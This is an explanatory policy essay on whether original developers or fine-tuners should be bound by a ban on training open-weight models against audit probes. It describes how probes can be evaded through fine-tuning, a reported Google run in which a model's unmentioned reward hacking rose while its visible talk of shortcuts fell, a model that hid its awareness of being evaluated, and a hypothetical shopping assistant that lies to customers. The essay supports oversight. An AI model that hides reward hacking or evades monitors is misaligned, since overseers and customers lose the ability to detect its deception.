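# Who Is Bound When Open AI Models Are Fine-Tuned Against Audit Monitors

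## The ban, the probes and the path of an open model after release

Audit monitors are tools that inspectors use to judge an AI model by more than its final answers. Some read the reasoning that a model writes before it replies, and others read the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Auditors want these tools because a model can give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons, and because it may behave better when it recognises a test. But a developer can also use a monitor in training, rewarding the model whenever the monitor flags nothing. A law or treaty could forbid this on the grounds that an auditor learns little from a monitor that the model has been trained to pass.

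When a model stays on its developer's servers, the ban clearly applies to the developer, because nobody else can train the model without the developer's help. But developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can then download, run and change them. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually takes far less computation than the original training, so many people besides the developer could carry out the forbidden training.

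In a hypothetical case, a regulator publishes a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers) to estimate whether a popular open-weight model is deceiving its user. Retailers start to ask for a low score before they buy any product built on that model. A six-person company sells a shopping assistant built on it, and the probe flags the assistant for falsely telling customers that stock is running out. The company fine-tunes the assistant until the probe no longer flags it, then uploads the new version to a public platform, where other firms download it. The assistant may have stopped lying, or it may lie exactly as before without the probe detecting it. The original developer had no part in this and may never have heard of the company, and the platform only stored the file.

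### What a probe computes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader.

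To build a probe, a researcher collects passages in which the model deceives and passages in which it does not, records the activations for both, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest formula gives a linear probe:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one per activation, that the fitting procedure chooses. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the total. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any total to a number between 0 and 1, so the score can be read like a probability. The score exceeds one half exactly when w·h + b is positive.

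Suppose the model had only two activations, and fitting the probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. When the shopping assistant answers a question honestly, its activations are h = (0.5, 1), so the total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 − 1 = −1 and the score is about 0.27. When it invents a shortage, its activations are h = (2, 0.5), so the total is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 and the score is about 0.92. On graph paper, the probe is a straight line with honest answers on one side and deceptive ones on the other. In a real model, the line becomes a flat surface in thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

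Fitting and running a probe can take very little computation. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes one that checks text for compliance with rules, using ten labelled pairs of examples for calibration and a single dot product for each score. A regulator could therefore fit a probe for every widely used open model. It is less clear how much trust the readings would deserve, and the paper acknowledges existing doubts about probes and the benchmarks researchers use to grade them.

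Auditors and companies already use tools of this kind. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire described probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting the way a task is graded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a more elaborate reader that translates activations into sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Anthropic then released trained versions of the reader for popular open models, so the regulator in the invented case would have a precedent for publishing monitors for models that other people fine-tune.

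A probe is specific to one model. The weights in w apply to that model's activations, and the same positions in an unrelated model's activations mean something else. A derivative model, made by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying another model, usually keeps its parent's layout, so the parent's probe still runs on it and returns a number. Retailers can therefore use the published probe to check the assistant, but the company can also train the model against it. Ordinary fine-tuning can shift the probe's readings too, even when nobody is trying to change them.

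### Why training against a monitor spoils it

In the numerical example, the fine-tuned assistant might score 0.27 where it used to score 0.92. Two changes could explain the drop. The assistant may have stopped inventing shortages, so its activations resemble those of an honest answer because the answer is honest. Or it may still invent them, but with activations that now fall on the other side of the line. Training that rewards only a low score rewards both changes equally, and the auditor cannot tell from the score which one occurred.

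An example with invented figures shows how much the auditor loses. Suppose 200 shopping assistants are on sale and half of them deceive customers. If no seller has trained against the probe, 95 of the 100 honest assistants and 10 of the 100 deceptive ones pass, meaning the probe doesn't flag them. An assistant that passes is then honest with a probability of 95/105, or about 90%. Now suppose every seller trains its assistant until it passes, and half the assistants still deceive customers. All 200 pass, so an assistant that passes has a 50% chance of being honest, the same as before the auditor used the probe. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

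Research has found that training can teach a model to evade a probe while the unwanted behaviour continues. It has also found that this can be avoided, which is the best argument against a sweeping ban. For *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen trained open models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The models became less harmful and more honest when the researchers kept refitting the probes as the models changed. The versions the researchers selected kept at least 95% of their general ability, and a freshly fitted probe could still detect the targeted property. The researchers present this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that nobody should ever train on interpretability signals.

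Their evidence comes from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and covers only two properties. Some of the improvement is also odd, because the models trained on harmfulness seldom refused dangerous requests and often responded as if the requests were harmless. One of them, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer was safe, but it suggests that the model had not learned why the request was dangerous.

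Still, a rule against all training with probes would outlaw a technique that may make models safer. A narrower rule could protect only the monitors that auditors rely on and leave developers free to train with their own probes. Either version would cover the shopping assistant. A published probe is fixed, so a company that trains only against it does none of the refitting that made the difference in those experiments.

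The ban on training against probes also preserves the evidence that probes provide, though this evidence falls short of proof. Interpretability researchers would like to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls this problem largely unsolved, even for open-weight models that anyone can inspect. A probe that fires gives an auditor a reason to look closer, while a quiet probe gives weaker reassurance because the examples used to fit it may have missed the kind of deception at hand.

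### The training error at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026) reported a real case of the problem on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes Google's safety work on its newest model. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, so the model also came under pressure not to mention the shortcuts.

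Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model's open talk of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a marked improvement. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

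Google also did a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the affected run. That run was small and did not involve a production model, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. The monitor also read text and was not a probe, so Google's figures do not measure how quickly a probe would lose its value under similar pressure.

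The Google case is still relevant because the mistake was so easy to make. Nobody at Google set out to hide anything, and the company had the staff and records to discover the mistake and publish it. The six people behind the shopping assistant could make the same mistake without ever finding out.

### From the developer to the user

Several parties handle an open-weight model before it reaches its user. The original developer trains it and publishes the parameters. This is enough for a release to count as open-weight, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI; the training data and code can stay private. The parameters usually go to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which stores models for people to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight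 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone.

Once a fine-tuner downloads a copy and trains it on private or rented machines, neither the developer nor the platform can see what happens to that copy. If the fine-tuner uploads the result, it appears on the platform as a new model under a new name. Someone else may fine-tune it again, or merge it with a different derivative, and upload the product. The end user may run one of these later models at home, or use it through a shop's website with no sign of where it came from. Casper and colleagues note that the stages often lie in different jurisdictions, and that it becomes hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. In the invented case, the firm that downloads the shopping assistant might tune it for its own catalogue and pass it on again.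 People would then be relying on the quiet probe to judge a model two steps removed from anyone who knows why the probe is quiet.

No one in this chain can recall an open model after its release. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b. A platform can delete a file, but the copies people have already made remain in use. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. They also list the ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that can spread from a few base models into everything built on them, so a breach by the original developer would also affect downstream models.

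It is unclear how many people downstream would bother to train against a probe. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, so plenty of people are willing to undo a developer's safety work. They do it because a model without safeguards does more of what they ask. Evading a probe, however, benefits a model's owner only when somebody else acts on the probe's reading. In the invented case, the retailers' demand for a low score gave people a reason to evade the probe. If audits come to determine who may sell what, the same motive will appear elsewhere.

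An authority's ability to reach fine-tuners also depends on the size of the model. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of malicious use among well-resourced actors. A model near the frontier may therefore have few enough fine-tuners for an authority to write to each one, while a small model may have thousands whom no authority could list. Tse and colleagues' framework excludes loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts outside human control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Anyone who wants the ban mainly as a guard against scheming models has to address that judgment.

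To fine-tune a model through a service, a customer sends training examples to a company, which runs the training on its own computers. The customer typically uses the finished model over the internet and never holds the parameters. Casper and colleagues explain that a company that controls access this way can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms. It can also withdraw a model and keep a record of the data and settings behind each one. If the six-person company had used such a service, a third party could have noticed what the training was for.

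Fine-tuning services offer incomplete protection against tampering. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers tampered with models through such services. Some services also tune open-weight models and give the customer the finished parameters, which can then be copied and shared like any other download. But while the service holds the model, one identifiable company can stop the training and has records of what took place. When an open model is passed from one developer to another, that control and those records are spread among people who may never have dealt with one another.

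### How far audits and promises have come

Outside audits of AI companies are only beginning. On 29 September 2026 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for AI in general. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

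The Accord contained no dates, but the administration supplied them on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. All the signatories develop models, and some, including OpenAI, release open weights. None signed as a fine-tuner of other companies' models, and no independent hosting platform signed.

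AI companies have begun to use monitors that read activations, which were previously confined to research. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants them because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so auditors who read only outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As companies rely more on such tools, they have more to lose if somebody trains a model against them.

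An auditor who sees only the finished model is badly placed to tell whether its developer trained it against audit monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies, because judging training practices requires access to the training pipelines and to the staff who design and run them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is feasible for a handful of large developers, but not for every small company that downloads a model.

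As of early December 2026, no law, bill or draft treaty appears to forbid training against audit monitors, and no company appears to have made a general commitment against it. The nearest thing to such a commitment is Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa illustrate this practice with the accidental run. It applies to the text written by models Google trains itself, not to probes or to outsiders who fine-tune Google's open Gemma models.

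Existing and proposed laws address training against monitors indirectly. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the law as requiring transparency and incident reports, prohibiting false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and setting penalties of up to $1 million. A developer that trained against a monitor and then cited the low score as proof of safety might violate the rule on misleading statements. Nothing in that summary prohibits the training itself. A bill in the US House would require third-party audits of frontier developers, as the regulatory news service MLex reported, and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency.

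The closest treaty proposal is a draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article VIII* would restrict research that undermines governments' ability to carry out the treaty's measures. If those measures included audits with probes, research on defeating the probes would fit that description. But the kinds of research the article lists, such as more efficient training methods, decentralised training and better chips, do not include training against monitors. The article also restricts research, and the company with the shopping assistant did none. It ran an ordinary fine-tuning job using a published model and a published probe.

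## The case for binding the original developer

An authority would struggle to find the six-person company in the invented case, and would struggle more to find the firms that tuned its assistant afterwards. The developer of the underlying model has an office, lawyers and a bank account. Much of the case for binding the original developer comes from that difference. It runs in four steps:

1. Few organisations train large models from scratch, and authorities know who they are and can make them pay.
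2. Each of these organisations decides whether to publish its weights, and outsiders cannot train the model on their own machines until it does.
3. A developer that publishes weights can foresee that other people will modify them.
4. A duty should rest on someone against whom an authority can enforce it, so this one should rest on the developer.

### Few developers, and one decision

Some US states already focus their AI laws on a small number of companies. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law on advanced AI in July 2026, he warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law puts its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with enormous amounts of computing power.

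At that size, developers really are few. But the model underneath a shopping assistant is probably much smaller. A rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens then takes

6 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^23 operations,

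which is less than 1% of the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. To cover such a model, a legislator would have to lower the threshold more than a hundredfold, and the duty would then fall on university groups and start-ups as well. They are still easier to find than fine-tuners, but not all of them are well resourced.

The developer decides whether to publish a model and cannot reverse that decision once people have made copies. Until then, an authority can deal with a single, known organisation that controls what happens to the model. However, the duty does not address models that are already public.

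Foreseeability is harder to establish. Developers publish weights partly so that others can adapt them, and anyone who follows the field knows that some people will remove the safeguards. But a developer could foresee modification in general without foreseeing that someone would train the model against an audit monitor. In the hypothetical case, this happened because a regulator published a probe and retailers began to ask for a low score, and both could happen a year or more after the model's release.

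How much that matters depends on the wording of the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's test, which requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", with the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The risk that a stranger will train against a probe might meet California's test but not New York's original one.

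An enforceable duty also does little good if the person bound by it cannot carry it out. A city could easily find car makers and fine them for every speeding driver, but the fines would slow nobody down unless the makers could build cars that cannot speed. So the argument depends on what a developer can do about training on somebody else's machine.

### Testing and hardening a model before release

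A developer could start by attacking its own model. In what Casper and colleagues call a model tampering evaluation, the evaluator modifies a copy of the model as a malicious user might, then measures the risk the modified copy poses. To test an audit monitor, the developer would fine-tune copies until the published probe stopped flagging them, then check whether they still deceived people.

The useful result is how much time and computing power it takes to fine-tune the model so that the probe no longer detects a behaviour the model still has. If an afternoon on one rented chip is enough, retailers should not rely on that probe for any derivative of the model. If it takes weeks on a large cluster, a low score on a six-person company's model is stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent.

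This test itself involves training against an audit monitor, so the ban would have to exempt it. The exemption could cover copies that the developer never deploys, provided the developer sends the results to the auditor. A developer can test only some of the ways to modify a model, and only against the probes that exist at the time. Testing is useful because it tells auditors how far to trust a probe, but it does not prevent anyone from training against that probe.

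A law could go further and require safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but research suggests these are hard to build. Anyone with the weights can easily switch off external filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Safeguards inside the model last longer, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them. Even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can weaken them. The realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning difficult.

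The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. In 2025 work that Casper and colleagues review, O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filters of this kind have sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, but Wallace and colleagues found one ineffective on gpt-oss. Overall, Casper and colleagues judge that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

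Deceiving customers looks much more like a tendency than a scientific domain, so there is no obvious set of documents to leave out of the training data. A shopping assistant needs to know what a shortage is, and any model that understands novels or news reports has learned what lying is. A safeguard specifically against training on a probe would also have to distinguish that training from ordinary fine-tuning, even though both change the model's activations. No published method appears to do this, so even the best-funded developer would not know how to comply with a law that required it.

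### What a licence can forbid

A developer could instead forbid the training in writing. An open-weight model may come with a model card, which describes the model; an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with it; and a licence, which grants the legal right to use, change and share it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all three for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

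Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 425 named a licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy that the card or the licence mentioned. The cards varied mainly with the company that wrote them. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thoroughly its card covered safety. The Apache 2.0 licence applied to 223 models and the MIT licence to 63, so these two software licences governed more than half.

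Neither Apache 2.0 nor the MIT licence leaves room for a ban on training against monitors. Programmers wrote both to let anyone do almost anything with a piece of code. Chae and colleagues explain that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions, does not require the recipient to accept further terms, and lists everything someone must do when passing the work on. The MIT licence is similarly permissive. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, also rules out any licence that discriminates against a field of endeavour. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate list of forbidden uses, the list contradicts the licence, and the licence will often prevail. A ban on training against monitors would have the same problem, because it restricts modifications that the licence already permits.

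This is already a practical problem. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and most were licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for them on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so someone could download a Qwen model, read everything that came with it and never learn that the policy exists.

Some developers write their own licences with the restrictions built in, as Meta does for Llama. These licences have a stronger legal basis, but US courts have been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without clear notice to the user. A software licence also rests on copyright, which protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers model weights, which a training process produces. If it does not, the developer has to rely on contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and these may not include the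 firm that downloads the shopping assistant from the six-person company.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would carry the use policy as an attachment and cover rights beyond copyright. Under such a licence, a ban on training against monitors would at least be coherent. It would also give fine-tuners notice, so they could not easily plead ignorance. But the developer would still have to discover the breach and then choose to sue one of its own users, probably a small company in another country, over training that did the developer no harm. A law can require developers to include the clause, but it is much harder to make them care about enforcing it.

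### When the developer runs the fine-tuning

Many developers also run fine-tuning services, where they can see the customer's data and keep records. They know the objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers. If the objective includes a probe's score, the developer can refuse the job. It can also let the auditor test the model before and after training with a held-out probe, which the auditor keeps secret.

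The developer of a closed model has almost complete control over whether customers can train against its probes. Customers without the weights cannot read the activations, so they cannot train against a probe unless the developer runs it or shares its scores. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning are easier to train against if the service shows customers that reasoning.

The control is weaker when the service tunes a model whose weights are already public. The six-person company could run the probe on its own machine, keep only the sales conversations that score low, and upload them as ordinary training data. The developer would see several thousand polite conversations about shoes, with no sign of how the company selected them. A reasonable rule would hold the developer responsible for what the service can observe and require customers to declare how they selected their data.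 A customer could still lie, but there would be a record of the false declaration.

A company can control a closed model and also release an open one, as OpenAI does. A rule that bound "the developer" in the same terms for both would be too lax for the closed model or too strict for the open one. The enforceability argument is strongest for the closed model, because the organisation that an authority can reach can also stop the fine-tuning.

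### Holding the weights back

Of the measures listed, only withholding the weights reliably keeps outsiders from training the model on their own machines. It also has the greatest drawbacks, some of them for safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study a system near the frontier. Researchers also used open models in the experiments where they trained models against probes and kept the probes useful. If developers stopped publishing weights, fewer people outside the large companies could find out whether audit monitors work.

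Staged release is less burdensome. The developer first offers the model through a service, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only later, with whatever changes seem necessary. During that period, it could learn whether customers try to train against monitors while it can still respond. This evidence would be incomplete, because the people most interested in evading a probe might wait for the weights.

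Withholding weights also works only for developers that a law can reach. If one country forbade its companies to publish weights, a retailer's supplier could build on Qwen instead. Nearly a fifth of the most popular models in Chae and colleagues' sample were already Qwen models. The ban on training against monitors would then protect the audits of models that fewer people used.

### The European duties

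The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It can meet this duty by following the Code of Practice, whose standard form covers the model's training data, capabilities, limits, intended uses and restrictions. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and mitigate that risk. A fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

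None of this makes the original provider answerable when somebody else trains the model against monitors. But the documentation duty gives a regulator a starting point, because a provider could use the form to state that fine-tuners must not train against audit monitors, and to explain which probes are no longer reliable and why.

The Act also gives developers an incentive not to restrict training in their licences. Chae and colleagues note that the documentation duty generally does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they carry systemic risk. A licence that forbade some kinds of training would probably no longer count as free and open-source, so a small developer that added the clause could have to produce documentation that its less careful competitors avoid.

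### California, New York and Illinois

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company that publishes a frontier model's weights has therefore deployed the model, and must publish a transparency report that gives its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

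The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model evading the control of its developer or user. Since deployment includes release for modification, a developer arguably has to consider how strangers will modify the model. That might cover a derivative trained to hide dangerous intentions, but an assistant that lies about how many shoes are left in stock falls far short of the definition.

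The developer has fewer duties after release. It must issue a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version itself, but not when a stranger does. The law usually doesn't bind the stranger either. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and on the most natural reading the six-person company counts only its own operations. Large developers must also publish a framework that addresses the security of unreleased weights and models that circumvent oversight during the developer's internal use, but neither requirement covers a model that people have already downloaded.

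One provision requires developers to report any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Somebody who tunes a model under Apache 2.0 has permission to do so. If the licence forbade training against monitors, that training would arguably be unauthorised, and the developer would acquire a reporting duty that it could have avoided by leaving the ban out.

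California had earlier considered addressing modification more directly. A California State Assembly analysis of what appears to be SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defines "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and treats a sufficiently large fine-tune of a covered model as a covered model itself. SB 53 is more modest and has no counterpart to either definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check what they say.

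New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The definitions in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, including the one for deployment, are nearly identical to California's. But New York adds that nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from asserting that another person may be responsible for a harm. A developer facing a claim over a derivative model would presumably argue that whoever tuned it is responsible.

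The Illinois law follows the same pattern. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. As in New York, a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes, so a retailer that bought a deceptive assistant could not sue under the Act.

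Together, these laws offer a way to bind original developers without a new statute. New York can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, and Illinois will send an auditor to check compliance. If a developer's framework said that it would not train against audit monitors, would refuse such jobs on its fine-tuning service and would test its open models for probe evasion before release, those commitments would become enforceable. But nothing obliges a developer to make them, and they could not bind people who download the model, since a company can only make commitments about its own conduct.

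### The federal review and the bills in Congress

The federal government has a voluntary procedure for reviewing new models before release, when a duty on the original developer would have most effect, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, which followed an executive order of 2 June and concerns cybersecurity risks. The White House had not published the framework at the time of that report. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that companies would submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

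The exemption can be defended on the grounds that open models were less capable than the best closed ones and that the administration did not want to burden American companies competing with China. But a duty on the original developer requires the opposite, because nobody can recall an open model after a bad review, so the review has to come before release. The review was never meant to examine training against monitors, so its scope shows only how reluctant the government was to interfere with open releases.

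In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger measure, a bill that would give developers a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text, and how much the duty of care would affect open models depends on whether "design" includes preparing for the changes users will make.

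By December, members of Congress had put forward three more proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would add little to a developer's duties over modified versions. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the approving agency could ask for tampering tests while the results could still affect the release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For an open model, that liability would depend on whether a version fine-tuned by someone else still counts as the developer's model.

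### Paying for what strangers do

If the original developer is bound, it faces something close to strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault. The main objection to binding original developers is that it would end open releases.

Some invented figures show the worry. Suppose that people make 2,000 derivatives of a popular open model in a year, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of being trained against an audit monitor. The chance that at least one breach occurs is

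1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86,

and the expected number of breaches is two. At $1 million each, the developer should expect to pay $2 million a year. If it managed to halve the rate of breaches through better licences and tougher safeguards, the expected bill would fall to $1 million, but the chance of at least one breach would still be 63%. Withholding the weights of its next model would keep that model's bill at nothing. The developer also earns nothing from each download, so a more popular model costs it more without bringing in more.

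The objection is probably overstated for the largest companies. Google or Nvidia could easily pay $2 million, and their reasons for publishing open models, such as attracting developers to their other products, might well be worth that much to them. The objection is much stronger for a university group or a start-up. It is also stronger for everyone if developers are liable for the harm a derivative does and not just for a fixed fine, because nobody can set an upper limit on that harm. Strict liability might therefore mean that only a few rich companies, and developers in countries without the rule, release open models.

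Supporters of an upstream duty can reply that it need not be strict. The law could require developers to run tampering tests and publish them, put the ban in the licence, tell fine-tuners which probes are off limits, and refuse forbidden jobs on their own services. A developer that did these things would have met its duty, whatever others later did with the model. The state laws already work roughly this way, since they require developers to publish documents and make an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

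Chae and colleagues answer a milder version of the objection, that disclosure rules and licence terms would chill innovation. They argue that people who read model cards and licences, unlike consumers faced with a privacy notice, have the technical skill to use the information, and that developers who neglect voluntary measures may invite heavier regulation. This is a persuasive defence of disclosure rules and licence terms, but it does not help a developer that a court could hold responsible for two thousand models it has never seen.

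A duty of conduct is fair to the developer and inexpensive enough that open releases would continue, but it does not cover the training that the ban is meant to stop. In the invented case, the developer could have tested its model, written the clause and named the probe before the six-person company downloaded anything. The company could then have trained its assistant until the probe stopped flagging anything, and the developer, the only organisation the law bound, would still have complied.

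## The case for binding the fine-tuner

In the invented case, the six-person company trained its assistant in a way that stopped the probe from flagging it. The company chose the examples, wrote the training objective and decided when to stop. Binding the fine-tuner puts the duty on whoever commits the forbidden act, as most prohibitions do. The fine-tuner is also the only party certain to know what the training rewarded, and it can usually comply by leaving the monitor out of training.

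### What the fine-tuner knows and controls

In most training, the objective is to lower a quantity called the loss. Suppose the company begins with a loss that measures how poorly the assistant imitates successful sales conversations. To get past the probe, it adds a second term:

loss = sales loss + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how hard the training pushes the probe's score down. The company complies by keeping λ at zero, so that the probe has no influence on the loss. This saves some computation, because the company doesn't have to run the probe at every step. The probe can also influence the training through the data, if the company keeps only the conversations that score low. To comply, the company skips this filtering.

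Nobody outside the company can see λ. The file it uploads contains billions of parameters but no record of the loss used to train them. A law about training objectives therefore has to apply to the people who write those objectives, although this lack of visibility also helps a dishonest company hide a breach.

Compliance takes no extra computing, but the company may lose sales because the retailers want a low score. It can get one honestly by changing the assistant's behaviour. The company could remove the conversations with invented shortages from its data and add some in which the assistant admits that there are plenty of shoes left. If the assistant stops lying, the probe may stop flagging it without further changes. This takes work, but a company whose product deceives customers should be doing it anyway.

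The ban is harder on a company whose honest assistant is flagged by mistake. In the invented figures used earlier, the probe flagged 5 of every 100 honest assistants, and ordinary fine-tuning can shift its readings further. The company has no lying to correct, and the ban stops it from training the assistant to avoid the flag. A fair rule would let the company ask the auditor to examine the assistant by other means or to refit the probe for the modified model. Otherwise, honest companies would lose business over errors they cannot correct, and some would be tempted to break the rule.

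### Why a ban costs small companies less than a duty to test

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider what regulators could require of anyone who modifies another organisation's model, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities or reporting risks and incidents. They also warn that regulation can affect small actors disproportionately.

A duty to test burdens small developers more than large ones because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose testing and documenting a modified model costs $30,000, whoever does it. That is 5% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $600,000, and 0.005% for one that earns $600 million. A student who publishes models as a hobby could not pay it. In food law, likewise, a small dairy can at no cost obey a ban on watering down milk, but sending every batch to a laboratory may cost it as much as it costs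 a large competitor.

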